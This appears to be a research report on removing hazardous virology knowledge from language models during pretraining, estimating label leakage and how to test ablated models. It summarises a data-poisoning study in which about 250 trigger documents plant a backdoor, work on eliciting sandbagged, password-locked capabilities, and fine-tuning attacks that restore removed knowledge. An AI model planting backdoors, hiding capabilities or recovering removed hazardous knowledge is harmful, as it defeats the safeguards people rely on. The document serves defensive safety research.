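The invented web corpus contains 10 billion forget tokens. The table shows three cases. A "blind spot" is a kind of text that the labels miss and the removable parameters do not absorb.

| What the labels miss | Missed tokens | Leaked with filtering | Leaked with localization |
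|---|---|---|---|
| 2% at random, leakage 0.01 | 200 million | 200 million | 2 million |
| 2%, half of it in a blind spot with leakage 1 | 200 million | 200 million | 101 million |
| 40% at random, leakage 0.02 | 4 billion | 4 billion | 80 million |

Under localization, labels that miss 40% of the concept at random (the third case) do less harm than labels that miss 2% with half the misses in a blind spot (the second case). The second case is also worse than its total suggests. In the third case, the 80 million leaked tokens are spread over the 50 equal subtopics of the earlier example, or 1.6 million per subtopic. In the second case, 100 million tokens could all concern one subtopic, and the model would then learn that subtopic from half of the training text about it. A developer should therefore report the leakage from random misses and from blind spots as well as the sum.

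Labelled documents can also leak some of the concept into the shared parameters. In the bilingual experiment by Shilov and colleagues, for example, labelled Spanish stories updated the embeddings, which stay in the model after ablation. Adding a separate term for this contribution would count it twice, because the leakage metric is calculated from the forget loss of the whole ablated model, which already reflects it.

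For the same reason, a leakage measured at one miss rate may be wrong at another. With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the model retained the equivalent of 965,000 tokens after training on 144 million unlabelled and 574 million labelled tokens. If all of that came from the unlabelled stories, 200 million missed virology tokens would leak 1.3 million at the same rate. If it all came from the labelled stories, the 9.8 billion labelled tokens in the invented corpus would leak about 16 million. A run with complete labels would help separate the two sources, because any leak in that run must come from labelled text.

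### Which input matters most

The next table starts from a middle case with 200 million missed tokens. Of these, 10% are in a blind spot with leakage 1 and the rest have leakage 0.01, which gives 21.8 million leaked tokens. Each row changes only one input.

| Input | Range | Leaked tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage outside the blind spot | 0.005 to 0.02 | 21 to 24 million |
| Leakage in the blind spot | 0.1 to 1 | 4 to 22 million |
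| Missed tokens | 100 million to 1 billion | 11 to 109 million |
| Share of misses in the blind spot | 0 to 50% | 2 to 101 million |

Shilov and colleagues measured the first range in their largest bilingual model, and it hardly affects the result. The upper limit for missed tokens is the most that could plausibly remain if an audit of 30,000 random unmarked documents found none. The other ranges are guesses, because nobody has measured leakage in a blind spot during pretraining. The estimated leak ranges from 500,000 tokens, with every input at its most favourable value, to 510 million, with every input at its worst.

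If 1% of the missed text is in a blind spot, that 1% contributes as much to the estimated leakage as the other 99%. Finding and labelling it would therefore reduce the estimate about twice as much as halving the leakage on the other misses.

### Why a measured leakage may not carry over

The published leakage figures come from small models and a corpus that was mostly forget data. If forget data made up 0.1% of the corpus, the removable parameters would learn under very different conditions. One way to compare experiments is by the share of forget data in the text that can update the removable parameters.

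| Setting | Share that is forget data |
|---|---|
| Bilingual stories, 20% of the Spanish unlabelled | 67% |
| Wikipedia, with biology as the concept | 4% |
| GRAM with half the labels, for one domain's module | About 1% |
| Invented corpus, with pools in the same proportions as for Wikipedia | 0.1% |

These shares follow from the published data mixtures and settings. In the last row, 99.9% of the text that can update the removable parameters is unrelated to virology. This text might train those parameters to represent general features, leaving them less specialized in virology when the model trains on a virology paper that was not labeled as virology.

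The invented corpus, however, has 9.8 billion labelled tokens, 17 times as many as the bilingual model was trained on. Localization could be easier in a real corpus than in the experiments if specialization depends on the number of labelled examples the parameters are trained on, but much harder if it depends on their share of the corpus. No published test has distinguished between these possibilities.

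Roland and colleagues provide a hint in an experiment with children's stories. They held the special topics at 20% of the training text and raised the number of topics from 4 to 20, so each topic's share fell from 5% to 1%. The compute ratio on removed topics rose modestly, staying between about 0.65 and 0.74, which means that removal got weaker. They attribute this to having less data to isolate each topic. But a model that never saw a topic would also fall less far behind the baseline if that topic were rarer, so part of the rise may be unrelated to localization.

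Their tests on dual-use text, where each domain makes up about 0.25% of the tokens, are closer to a realistic base rate. They show that a module can specialize in something that rare, but they do not cover blind spots or give a leakage figure. GRAM's compute ratio was 0.60 with half the labels missing, and converting that into a leakage figure would require training ordinary models on several smaller amounts of the same special text.

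A developer could measure leakage at the true base rate in a smaller model, but the amount leaked can be too small to detect. For example, a training run of 10 billion tokens would contain 10 million forget tokens. With a 2% miss rate, 200,000 of them would be unlabelled, and a leakage of 0.01 would correspond to 2,000 tokens, or about two documents, which a loss measurement is unlikely to distinguish from zero. Removing half the labels would raise the figure to 50,000 tokens, which might be measurable, but leakage at a 50% miss rate may differ from leakage at 2%.

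The developer can also change the conditions by making the uncertain pool smaller. Suppose it contains only the 1% of unmarked documents with the highest classifier scores, and the rest go into the confident retain pool. Forget data would then make up about 8% of the text that can update the removable parameters. If that 1% contains 90% of the missed documents, as in the earlier audit example, the other 20 million missed tokens enter the retain pool and leak in full. If the 180 million missed tokens in the uncertain pool have a leakage of 0.01, the total leak is again 21.8 million tokens. Under these assumptions, the smaller pool reduces the total only if leakage would exceed about 0.11 with nearly everything in the uncertain pool.

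### From leaked tokens to knowledge

A loss curve gives a first idea of how much of the subject a model can learn from the leaked tokens. Suppose the loss on virology text falls with the number n of virology tokens according to

$$L(n) = L_0\left(1 + \frac{n}{n_0}\right)^{-\alpha}$$

Here L₀ is the loss of a model trained without any virology, and n₀ is roughly how many virology tokens its general training is equivalent to. Roland and colleagues fit the same kind of curve to training steps. The table shows how much of the improvement from 10 billion tokens the model would keep with α = 0.05.

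| Leaked tokens | If n₀ is 1 million | If n₀ is 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 14% | 3% |
| 80 million | 53% | 36% |
| 101 million | 56% | 39% |
| 200 million | 63% | 48% |

The values of α and n₀ are invented, so only the pattern matters. Cutting the leak from 200 million tokens to 101 million makes little difference, while cutting it to 2 million removes most of the remaining improvement. To get real percentages, a developer has to fit the curve to ordinary models trained on different amounts of the forget data.

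An attacker may want only a handful of facts or steps, and loss is an indirect measure of whether a model has learned them. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) measures a model's sample efficiency by how well it recalls facts as a function of how often they appeared in training. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) measured this relationship by adding invented facts to the training text of models with 360 million parameters. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures. It rose quickly over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000.

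The leakage estimate can be restated in these terms. Suppose 1,000 of the 10 million virology documents explain a certain technique.

- With 2% of documents missed at random, a filtered model sees 20 explanations.
- Localization with a leakage of 0.01 reduces this to the equivalent of 0.2.
- With 40% missed at random and a leakage of 0.02, the equivalent is 8.
- If the whole technique falls in a blind spot, the model gets all 1,000.

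If the technique follows the curve for invented facts, the last model would learn it about as well as it could, and the others would learn it partly or hardly at all. This assumes that leakage measured on average loss also applies to single facts, which nobody has checked.

A model may also know a fact that rarely appears in its training data. In *LMEnt* (2025), a model with 1 billion parameters learned some of the rarest facts, which occurred 1 to 10 times. *From Data to Knowledge* points out that a model can sometimes work out or guess an answer from other facts. A developer should therefore not treat any particular number of exposures as safe.

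If the 200 million missed tokens are 20 million unique tokens, each appearing ten times, they cover less of the subject than 200 million unique tokens would, but the model trains on each one ten times. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that the value of repetition depends strongly on the domain. Repeated mathematics could largely replace new mathematics, whereas Wikipedia text lost much of its value after heavy repetition. Counting unique tokens and copies separately allows for both possibilities.

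Some documents also matter far more than their length suggests. A complete laboratory protocol of 1,000 tokens may help an attacker more than a million tokens of review articles, yet it adds almost nothing to the total. The simplest remedy is to treat protocols as a separate category in the calculation, with their own audit and miss rate.

### What poisoning experiments say about small amounts

Research on data poisoning suggests that a few documents can be enough. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tried to plant a hidden behaviour, or backdoor, in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents through the training data.

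With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. If that many tokens were also enough to teach a model virology, even the favourable case of 2 million leaked tokens would be nearly five times as many as it takes.

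But the backdoor is a single rule that every poisoned document contains. Learning it is more like learning one fact from 250 exposures than like learning virology, and 250 is also within the steep part of the curve for invented facts. Souly and colleagues say they tested only a narrow set of backdoors, and they leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data. Their result therefore suggests that a model could learn a single technique from a few hundred missed documents that explain it, but it does not show that a model could learn a whole subject from 420,000 assorted tokens.

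In the smaller experiments, the model needed more poisoned documents in total to learn the backdoor when each batch contained more of them, possibly because the number of separate updates matters. Randomly missed documents are spread thinly through the corpus, so each one would have more effect. But continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, so a model may partly forget a missed document that it sees early.

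Ordinary facts can behave differently. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) mixed invented biographies into web text and varied their share. Models with 410 million parameters memorized almost none of the facts in 1.28 million biographies when the biographies made up 30% of the text, but about 80% when they made up 40%. Below a threshold share, more training barely helped. One model with 70 million parameters was trained on each of 320,000 biographies about 3,000 times and still recalled almost nothing.

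Gu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity. A model minimizes its average loss by storing whatever reduces loss most per unit of capacity, so it may store common patterns in web text instead of a rare biography. Whether it learns a fact therefore depends on how often that fact appears relative to everything else. The 70-million-parameter models began to learn when each biography made up about one token in a million. For the 410-million-parameter models, the threshold was between one in 4.3 million and one in 3.2 million.

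These numbers remove much of the apparent conflict with the poisoning result. The poison made up about 1.6 tokens in a million for the 13-billion-parameter model, a larger share than even the 70-million-parameter models needed to start learning biographies. The comparison is rough because the two kinds of text are so different, but both results fit the idea that a model readily learns one thing if it appears often enough.

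Such a threshold would widen the gap between random and systematic misses. If the labels miss a random 2% of documents, every technique becomes fifty times rarer, which could push many below the threshold even under filtering, while a technique in a blind spot keeps its original frequency. Gu and colleagues also found that models learned more when the same share of text covered fewer biographies, since each one appeared more often.

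The finding that the threshold falls as models grow is more worrying for a developer. A small test model may learn nothing from the missed documents while a larger model, trained on the same mixture, learns most of what they contain. Finding no leakage in the small model would then be weak evidence that the model the developer plans to release has none.

### Removal in larger models

Roland and colleagues provide the main evidence on how removal changes with scale. They trained GRAM models with complete labels, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and increased the data in proportion, from about 2.4 million to 250 million tokens per special domain. Larger models fell further behind a baseline of the same size on the removed domains, and GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size. The two largest sizes had only one run each.

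They suspect that small models improve on a special domain mostly by learning general language, which they can also get from other text. Larger models gain more from the domain's own content, so they lose more when it is missing. If so, the trend comes mainly from never learning the domain, and GRAM shows it because it imitates filtering well.

The trend is also relative. Roland and colleagues note that bigger models are still better at the removed domains in absolute terms. Suppose a small baseline has a loss of 3.2 on virology text and its ablated version 3.3, while a large baseline has 2.4 and its ablated version 2.7. Removal raised the large model's loss by three times as much, but its ablated version still predicts virology text far better than the small baseline does. An attacker cares about what the model can do, so a falling compute ratio does not by itself make a larger model safer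 than a smaller one.

These runs had complete labels, so they do not show the effect of missed documents at scale. A larger corpus with the same base rate and miss rate contains more missed tokens, so leakage per missed token has to fall in proportion to keep the total leaked amount constant. Roland and colleagues tested missing labels only at 400 million parameters, so it is unknown whether leakage falls that fast in larger models.

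## Testing what remains after removal

A leakage estimate predicts how much of the concept should survive ablation, but the developer has to test the ablated model to find out how much did. A poor result doesn't always mean the knowledge is gone, because ablation may have damaged the whole model or suppressed a few important words.

### Forget loss and suppressed words

Forget loss is the usual starting point because it takes little compute and needs only ordinary text. The developer should report it with the loss on general text. Reading a few outputs also helps. Roland and colleagues gave their children's-story model an opening in which a boy hears a whirring sound outside his home. The boy found a small alien when the module for alien stories was active. After they removed the module, the story was still coherent, but it was about tiny robots working in the fields.

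A few words can also cause a high forget loss. If ablation cuts the probability of "virus" to one in a million, even where it is the right word, the loss is 13.8 each time the word occurs. The model may still contain information about where the word belongs.

Logit calibration, the per-token correction that Shilov and colleagues used in the bilingual experiment, deals with this. For each token v, it adds a trained number b to the logit z, the score that the model converts into a probability:

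$$p(v \mid \text{context}) = \frac{e^{\,z_v + b_v}}{\sum_w e^{\,z_w + b_w}}$$

Training minimizes the forget loss plus 100 times the retain loss, so it cannot lower the forget loss by making the model much worse at other text.

Suppose the ablated model gives "virus" a probability of one in a million where the word belongs and one in a billion elsewhere. Adding 11.5 to the word's logit raises these probabilities to about 9% and one in 10,000. The loss on the word falls from 13.8 to 2.4, which shows that the model still distinguished the two contexts. If the probability were one in a million everywhere, the same change would also make "virus" 9% likely in a soup recipe, and the heavy weight on retain loss would prevent the change.

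Calibration uses one number per token, so it can only undo suppression that is the same in every context. It can't correct a model that gives "virus" a low probability in scientific papers but not in news reports.

### Loss on individual tokens

Even a calibrated average could depend on a few tokens with extreme losses. Shilov and colleagues checked for this by plotting the loss of every token in their biology test articles. Their SGTM model had more tokens with moderately high losses than the filtered models did, and not just a few extreme ones.

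Roland and colleagues examined individual sentences they had chosen as illustrations. In one about dormant herpes infections, removing the virology module raised the loss on words such as "latency" and "viral" but hardly changed it on ordinary grammatical words, as one would expect from removing specialized knowledge.

But the same pattern appeared with MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to make its predictions on forget text as uncertain as possible. Fine-tuning mostly reverses MaxEnt. Token losses therefore show which words removal affects, but not whether the knowledge behind them is gone.

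### Question-answering benchmarks

Questions test facts more directly than loss does, but a model can answer some of them without knowing the subject. On the biology part of WMDP, always choosing the longest answer gives 46% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. *Deep Ignorance* found 405 questions that three language models all answered correctly from the options alone. The scores in the table come from the paper's first version and differ slightly from those quoted earlier, which come from a later version.

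| Model | All 1,273 questions | 405 guessable questions | Other 868 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Keyword filter throughout | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Keyword filter, then the cascade for annealing data | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

Across all questions, the keyword filter seems to remove slightly more knowledge than the combination with the cascade. That lead comes entirely from the guessable questions. On the other 868, the combination seems to remove more, but the difference is well within the margin of error of about three percentage points.

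Both filtered models still score well above 25% on the harder questions. To test whether these scores reflect knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues also showed the models each question without its options and compared the probabilities of the four answers, adjusted for length. The filtered models then did no better than chance, so some of their above-chance performance on multiple-choice questions probably comes from comparing the options.

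Filtering might also have removed practice with the test format. The researchers checked this by fine-tuning an unfiltered and a filtered model on almost 99,000 other multiple-choice questions. Both gained about two percentage points on the biology test, so unfamiliarity with the format does not explain the gap between them.

None of these questions tests whether a model could guide someone through laboratory work.

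### Relearning tests

A relearning test fine-tunes the ablated model on forget data and measures how fast the knowledge returns. If it returns after very little training, much of it was probably still in the weights. With enough text, any model can learn the subject from scratch, so a result is hard to interpret unless the amount of fine-tuning is reported with it.

Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned their Wikipedia models on equal amounts of biology and other text until the biology loss fell to that of the unfiltered baseline. They included a model treated with RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which disrupts a trained model's internal activity on text about the topic to be forgotten. The last column compares the fine-tuning budget with the 137 million biology tokens in the original corpus.

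| Model | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens | Share of the original biology text |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million | 9% |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million | 62% |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million | 67% |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million | 67% |

SGTM's model was slightly worse at general text, so its small lead over the weak filter may have come from being slower to learn anything. Shilov and colleagues therefore repeated the test with earlier checkpoints of the filtered models that had about the same general loss as SGTM. The weak filter and SGTM then needed about the same number of steps.

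SGTM's biology loss also fell faster at first than the weakly filtered model's. Shilov and colleagues suggest that ablation removed some of the knowledge only superficially. Missed biology articles alone are unlikely to explain the faster drop, because the weakly filtered model trained on the same articles.

The advantage of filtering over unlearning varies a lot between experiments. In the Wikipedia test, the model trained with the weak filter needed 6.5 times as many tokens as the RMU model to reach the baseline. Rathi and Radford trained models of 1.8 billion parameters to lack medical knowledge and found a ratio of 1.5 when they filtered whole documents, 3 when they masked the loss on individual medical tokens, and 13 when they removed those tokens. RMU also lost robustness faster than filtering as models grew.

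Roland and colleagues used a much smaller budget. For each removed domain, they fine-tuned their 800-million-parameter models on 512 passages, or about 0.5 million tokens, for up to 200 passes and kept the best result. This fine-tuning undid most of MaxEnt's effect, but their own method, GRAM, resisted it about as well as filtering did. They say the budget represents a limited attacker, and that even filtered models should partly recover with much more data.

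This budget was the same number of tokens for every model size. It equals about 22% of the original text on each domain for the smallest model, but only 0.2% for the largest. The larger models recovered less, partly because this share was smaller. A developer should therefore report the budget both in tokens and as a share of the original forget data.

*Deep Ignorance* reports the largest attack of this kind, in which O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned 6.9-billion-parameter models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of WMDP papers. They compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains adapters to scramble a model's internal activity on text about the knowledge to be removed. The filtered models were the most resistant in all but one comparison. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore biology knowledge in the filtered models.

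This does not make 305 million tokens a safe limit, because the attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs and a longer run would cost little more. O'Brien and colleagues think good training text is harder for an attacker to get than computing time, since WMDP's datasets and questions reportedly cost over $200,000 to make.

A model's benchmark score can rise during fine-tuning without the model learning facts. In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on biology papers that a language model had rewritten to contain false information. The training often raised the models' scores. Models should not learn correct answers from false papers, so the researchers suspect that the models got better at guessing from biological vocabulary. A second fine-tuning run on such papers could serve as a control.

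To test NULLs, Ghosal and colleagues fine-tuned the model on part of the Harry Potter books and measured its loss on the rest, to distinguish recovered knowledge from memorization of the fine-tuning text. With the books' mask off, the model relearned them no faster than a model that had never trained on them, whereas the unlearning method negative preference optimization (NPO) lost its effect within 10 steps. The test assumes that the attacker can't switch the mask back on.

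Of these localized models, only SGTM's had labels from a real topic classifier. Roland and colleagues ran their relearning tests on models with complete labels, and the Harry Potter labels were exact for the books. None of these tests shows how fast a model relearns a subtopic that the labels missed entirely.

### Searching for hidden capabilities

Other researchers build models that hide a capability, then try to recover it. One common method is password locking, which trains a model to answer correctly only when the prompt contains a certain string. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes fine-tuning as a strong way to recover such a capability, because a few correct demonstrations are enough. The paper also recovers hidden capabilities by changing the activity of selected attention heads, which has little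 effect on accuracy when the model isn't underperforming on purpose.

A model's internal activity can reveal information that its answers do not. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) used 20 versions of an open model, each trained to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The paper tested whether a method could identify the word from the model's internal activity on a generic prompt, without using any of its output. The method did about as well as a tool trained for the purpose.

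Tests for remaining knowledge can also optimize the prompt. Ghosal and colleagues searched for the shortest prompt that made a model reproduce a passage from Harry Potter. A short prompt that produces a long passage suggests that the passage is stored in the weights. With the mask off, the results were similar to those of a model retrained without the books.

Unlike a password-locked model, an ablated model was not trained to hide anything. But ablation may leave knowledge stored in the model and interrupt its path to the output, in which case these methods could find it. A failed search is weaker evidence than a successful one, since another method might still find the knowledge.

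Fine-tuning can bring out an existing capability or teach a new one, and a higher score alone does not show which happened. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) offers a formal framework for telling them apart. A simpler check is to fine-tune the model on some facts and test it on unrelated facts from the same subject. If the model also recovers the unrelated facts, and does so faster than a model never trained on the subject, the fine-tuning text cannot be the only source of that knowledge.

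### Comparison with a retrained model

All of these tests need a reference, and the best one is a model trained in the same way without the forget data. It shows how much a model can predict or relearn from everything else. Ghosal and colleagues retrained their Wikipedia model without an article, and it could still predict some facts stated only in that article. An ablated model that predicts those facts too has not necessarily kept anything from the article.

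The children's-story experiment by Roland and colleagues shows how misleading a result can be without this reference. They fine-tuned each model for 75 steps on 128 short passages per removed topic.

| Method | Compute ratio on removed topics | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| MaxEnt | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM reached 0.86 and the filtered models, which never trained on the topics, reached 0.87, so GRAM's score is not evidence that removal failed. Each average comes from three runs, and the difference is within their uncertainty. MaxEnt recovered almost completely.

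A retrained model is a clean reference only if its developer knows where all the forget data is. This was true of the translated Spanish stories, but not of biology on Wikipedia. The filtered Wikipedia models trained on whatever biology the classifier had missed. Matching them therefore shows that SGTM did as well as filtering, but doesn't show that the biology was gone. The general text in Roland and colleagues' dual-use experiment included educational web pages, some of which probably covered virology, so their filtered models would have learned from those pages too.

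Retraining a large model for comparison also takes as much compute as training the model itself. A developer can avoid a second pretraining run by adding invented facts to the training corpus, written in the style of text the labels are likely to miss. The developer leaves these documents unlabelled and, after ablation, compares the model's accuracy on these facts with its accuracy on similar invented facts that never appeared in training. Any clear difference is leakage. This method tests only the styles the developer thought to imitate.

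### When the labels and the test share a blind spot

The error most likely to mislead a developer is choosing test material with the same classifier that labelled the training data. If a virology classifier misses papers on plant viruses, for example, the test set will omit them too. The removal could then score perfectly on the test even if all the model's knowledge of plant viruses remained.

Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment has this weakness. Fine-tuning does not reveal it if the developer measures recovery on the same test articles.

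The filter and the test can share sources even when the classifier isn't used to select the test. O'Brien and colleagues built their filter from the WMDP papers, attacked the finished models with the same papers and measured the result with WMDP questions. Their experiment is good evidence about the knowledge that WMDP covers, but a dangerous technique outside WMDP could pass through the filter without affecting any score.

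A developer who reports only the average score can miss a leak, even with a good test set. Suppose virology has 50 equally large subtopics, and a model retrained without any virology answers 30% of the questions on each one correctly. The ablated model also scores 30% on 49 of them, but 60% on plant viruses, as high as a model with nothing removed.

| Test of 1,000 questions | Result for the ablated model | Apparent conclusion |
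|---|---|---|
| Questions based on documents the classifier marked | 30.0% on average | Complete removal |
| Expert questions on all 50 subtopics | 30.6% on average | Complete removal |
| The same expert questions, by subtopic | 60% on plant viruses, 30% on the others | One subtopic leaked |

The margin of error on 1,000 questions is almost three percentage points, so the extra 0.6 points would go unnoticed. The leak shows up in the breakdown by subtopic, but 20 questions per subtopic are too few to confirm it. A model with a true accuracy of 30% has about a 0.5% chance of getting at least 12 of 20 right by luck, but the chance of this happening in at least one of 50 subtopics is about 23%. With 100 questions per subtopic, a score of 60% would be far too high to explain by luck.

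Subject experts should therefore build the test set from their own knowledge and sources, without seeing the keyword list or the classifier's scores. They should first list the subtopics, languages and kinds of writing that matter, then collect enough material for each. The most dangerous subtopics need the most questions, even if they are rare on the web.

The developer should compare the ablated model with the baseline and the retrained model separately in each language, because a low score on Russian questions might only mean that the model is bad at Russian. If the baseline scores 50% on these questions and the retrained model scores 28%, a score of 29% after ablation suggests successful removal, while 45% suggests that Russian text leaked.

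The people who improve the labels should not use this test set. Once they add its documents to the classifier's training data, a good result is no longer strong evidence about similar text that the classifier has never seen. The experts can collect a separate set for finding gaps in the labels.

The same material makes relearning tests more informative. The developer could fine-tune the ablated model on influenza papers and test it on plant viruses. The retrained model might also improve after the same fine-tuning, because the subjects overlap. If the ablated model improves much more, it probably kept knowledge of plant viruses that the first test did not detect.

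### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

Removing knowledge from the weights does not stop a model from using the same knowledge when it appears in the prompt. If a user pastes in a paper, or the model finds one with a search tool, the model only has to interpret the text rather than recall its contents from training.

O'Brien and colleagues tested filtered and unfiltered models on 1,000 questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from the abstracts of WMDP papers. Both kinds of model performed well in the "open-book" version, where the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the passage, so it could complement filtering. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

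Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to have the same weakness. But the open-book test was easy, because the researchers had asked for questions that a non-expert could answer using the abstract. An attacker might need the model to adapt a long protocol or find a mistake in it, which takes background knowledge as well as reading. Removal could make those tasks harder, but this experiment did not measure that.

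How much this matters depends on who controls the model's inputs. A company that runs its own model can screen prompts and search results, and could give only vetted users access to a database of virology papers. Nobody can enforce such limits once the weights are public. Even then, an attacker has to find the right document first, and someone who already has it gains less from the model.

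## What removal claim the evidence can support

The claim "We deleted the virology module" can be true even if the model retains a lot of virology knowledge. A developer who reports a removal should therefore specify which of four claims, ordered from narrow to broad, the evidence supports.

| Name | Claim | Kind of support |
|---|---|---|
| Update claim | No labelled document updated the shared parameters | Provable from the training procedure |
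| Filtering claim | The ablated model matches one trained without the labelled documents | Provable for some training methods, statistical for the rest |
| Concept claim | The ablated model matches one trained without any forget data | Statistical, and only as good as the audit of the labels |
| Capability claim | The model cannot perform the task | Tests can disprove it but never prove it |

Unless the labels are perfect, the filtering and concept claims use different reference models. The filtering claim uses a model trained without the labelled documents. In the invented web corpus, that model is still trained on the 200,000 virology documents that the labels missed, but not on the 9.99 million harmless documents labelled by mistake. The concept claim uses a model trained without any forget data, which is trained on all of the harmless documents and none of the missed ones.

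### What an auditor can check

The update claim is about what the training program did, so an auditor has to inspect the code and the training log. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that the finished weights are not enough. A training step uses the average gradient of a small batch, and different batches can have almost the same average. A dishonest developer could therefore forge the log by replacing a document with others that produce almost the same update. Thudi and colleagues conclude that the only auditable claim a developer can make is that it ran a particular algorithm.

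Forging may be difficult in practice. *The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) proves under mild assumptions that suitable replacement data is very rare, so an auditor could in principle detect false claims. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes zero-knowledge proofs, which let an outsider verify a computation without seeing its private data, and adds defences against two known forging methods.

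Most published localization methods do not fully meet the update claim, even with an accurate log. In selective gradient masking (SGTM), Shilov and colleagues let all data update the normalization weights, a small set of parameters that rescale activity within the network. In their Spanish experiment, labelled stories also updated the embeddings. The main text of Anthropic's post on GRAM describes the general-purpose weights as frozen while the model learns from virology text, but in the 800-million-parameter experiment, labelled batches updated those weights half the time.

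### Exact unlearning

The filtering claim has a precise form in research on deleting personal data. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) compares training on all the data and then unlearning a chosen part with training without that part from the start. Training involves randomness, so each procedure could produce many different models. Unlearning is exact if any given model is as likely to result from one procedure as from the other.

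Retraining from scratch meets this definition. Bourtoule and colleagues reduce the work with SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training.

1. Divide the training data into separate shards, with each example in only one shard.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, adding the data in slices and saving the weights before each new slice.
3. Combine the models' predictions, for example by majority vote.
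4. To remove an example, go back to the weights saved before its slice and retrain only that shard's model from there.

With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA handled eight removal requests on a shopping dataset 4.63 times as fast as full retraining and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, it was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 requests, and accuracy fell by about 19 points. Starting from a pretrained network reduced the accuracy loss to about two points.

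The advantage disappears when requests affect most of the shards. Eight randomly placed examples fall in about 6.7 of 20 shards on average, and sixty fall in about 19. Millions of randomly placed virology documents would affect all 20. A developer could instead put every document marked as virology in one shard and later discard the model trained on it, which would remove those documents exactly. But the virology documents that the marking missed would be in the other 19 shards. Each of the remaining models would also have trained on only a small part of the corpus.

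### Certified removal and its epsilon

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, allow a small, measured difference between the two procedures. Let A be the training algorithm, D the training data, x the example to remove, and M the procedure that edits the trained model. M gives ε-certified removal if, for every set T of possible models,

$$e^{-\varepsilon} \le \frac{P\big(M(A(D), D, x) \in T\big)}{P\big(A(D \setminus x) \in T\big)} \le e^{\varepsilon}$$

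The numerator is the probability of getting a model in T by training on everything and then removing x. The denominator is the probability of getting one by training without x. If ε is 0, the two procedures are indistinguishable, as they are when x is removed by retraining without it. If ε is 0.1, the probabilities differ by at most about 10.5%, and if ε is 1, by at most a factor of about 2.7.

Suppose someone inspecting the final model initially thinks it equally likely that x was removed or was never there. With an ε of 0.1, inspecting the model can make them at most 52.5% sure of either answer. With an ε of 1, the limit is 73%. A looser version of the definition allows a small probability δ that the bound fails, which Guo and colleagues set to 0.0001 in their experiments.

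Their method works for linear models. It takes one Newton step, which moves the weights close to where training without x would have put them. The small remaining error could reveal something about x, so they hide it by adding a random term to the loss during training. In a scene-recognition test with an ε of 1, the method allowed more than 10,000 removals before retraining became necessary, although accuracy was 83.3% instead of 88.6%.

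The linear model in that test used features from a network trained on public images, and the guarantee did not cover the network itself. Guo and colleagues list models with non-convex losses, which include language models, as unsupported. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) finds that removing even a single example with one Newton step can require enough noise to damage what the model should keep, and that two steps need much less noise.

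### A guarantee about a list

Exact unlearning and certified removal both start from a list of examples to remove. In the formula, x is an input to M, and the comparison data D∖x contains everything else, including any virology paper the labels missed.

If a developer retrains the model from scratch without the 19.8 million marked documents in the invented corpus, this is exact unlearning with an ε of 0, the strongest guarantee the definition allows. But the new model still trains on the 200 million virology tokens that the labels missed.

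Differential privacy, which limits how much any single example can affect a trained model, does not need a list of documents to remove. Guo and colleagues note that a model trained this way satisfies certified removal without any editing. But for a group of k examples, the limit weakens from ε to kε. Even with an ε of 0.01 per document, 200,000 missed documents would give a total of 2,000, and a bound of e²⁰⁰⁰ is too loose to be useful. Private training is also designed to let a model learn what many documents have in common, which includes most of virology. It can also greatly reduce accuracy. In a digit-recognition test with an ε of about 0.1, a fully private network was only 22.7% accurate.

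### Why strict routing is not the same as filtering

Strict routing is not enough to support the filtering claim, even though it stops labelled documents from updating the shared parameters. Bourtoule and colleagues note that every training update depends on all the earlier ones. In a localized model, labelled documents change the removable parameters, which then help to predict other documents and so affect what the shared parameters learn from those documents.

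A model with two weights is enough to show this. Let its prediction be s + r, where s is shared and r is removable, and let the loss be half the squared error. With a step size of 0.5, a document with target y changes the shared weight by

$$s \leftarrow s + 0.5\,(y - s - r)$$

Both weights start at 0. Labelled virology documents then raise r to 0.8, and strict routing keeps s at 0. The table shows s after one more document, which has no label and runs through both weights.

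| Next document | Target | s after strict routing | s after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed virology document | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Retain document | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |

Labelled documents never update the shared weight s, but its value still depends on them in both rows. The first row shows absorption. In the second, training adjusts s to cancel an unhelpful contribution from the removable weight, so after ablation the model predicts −0.4 where a filtered model would predict 0.

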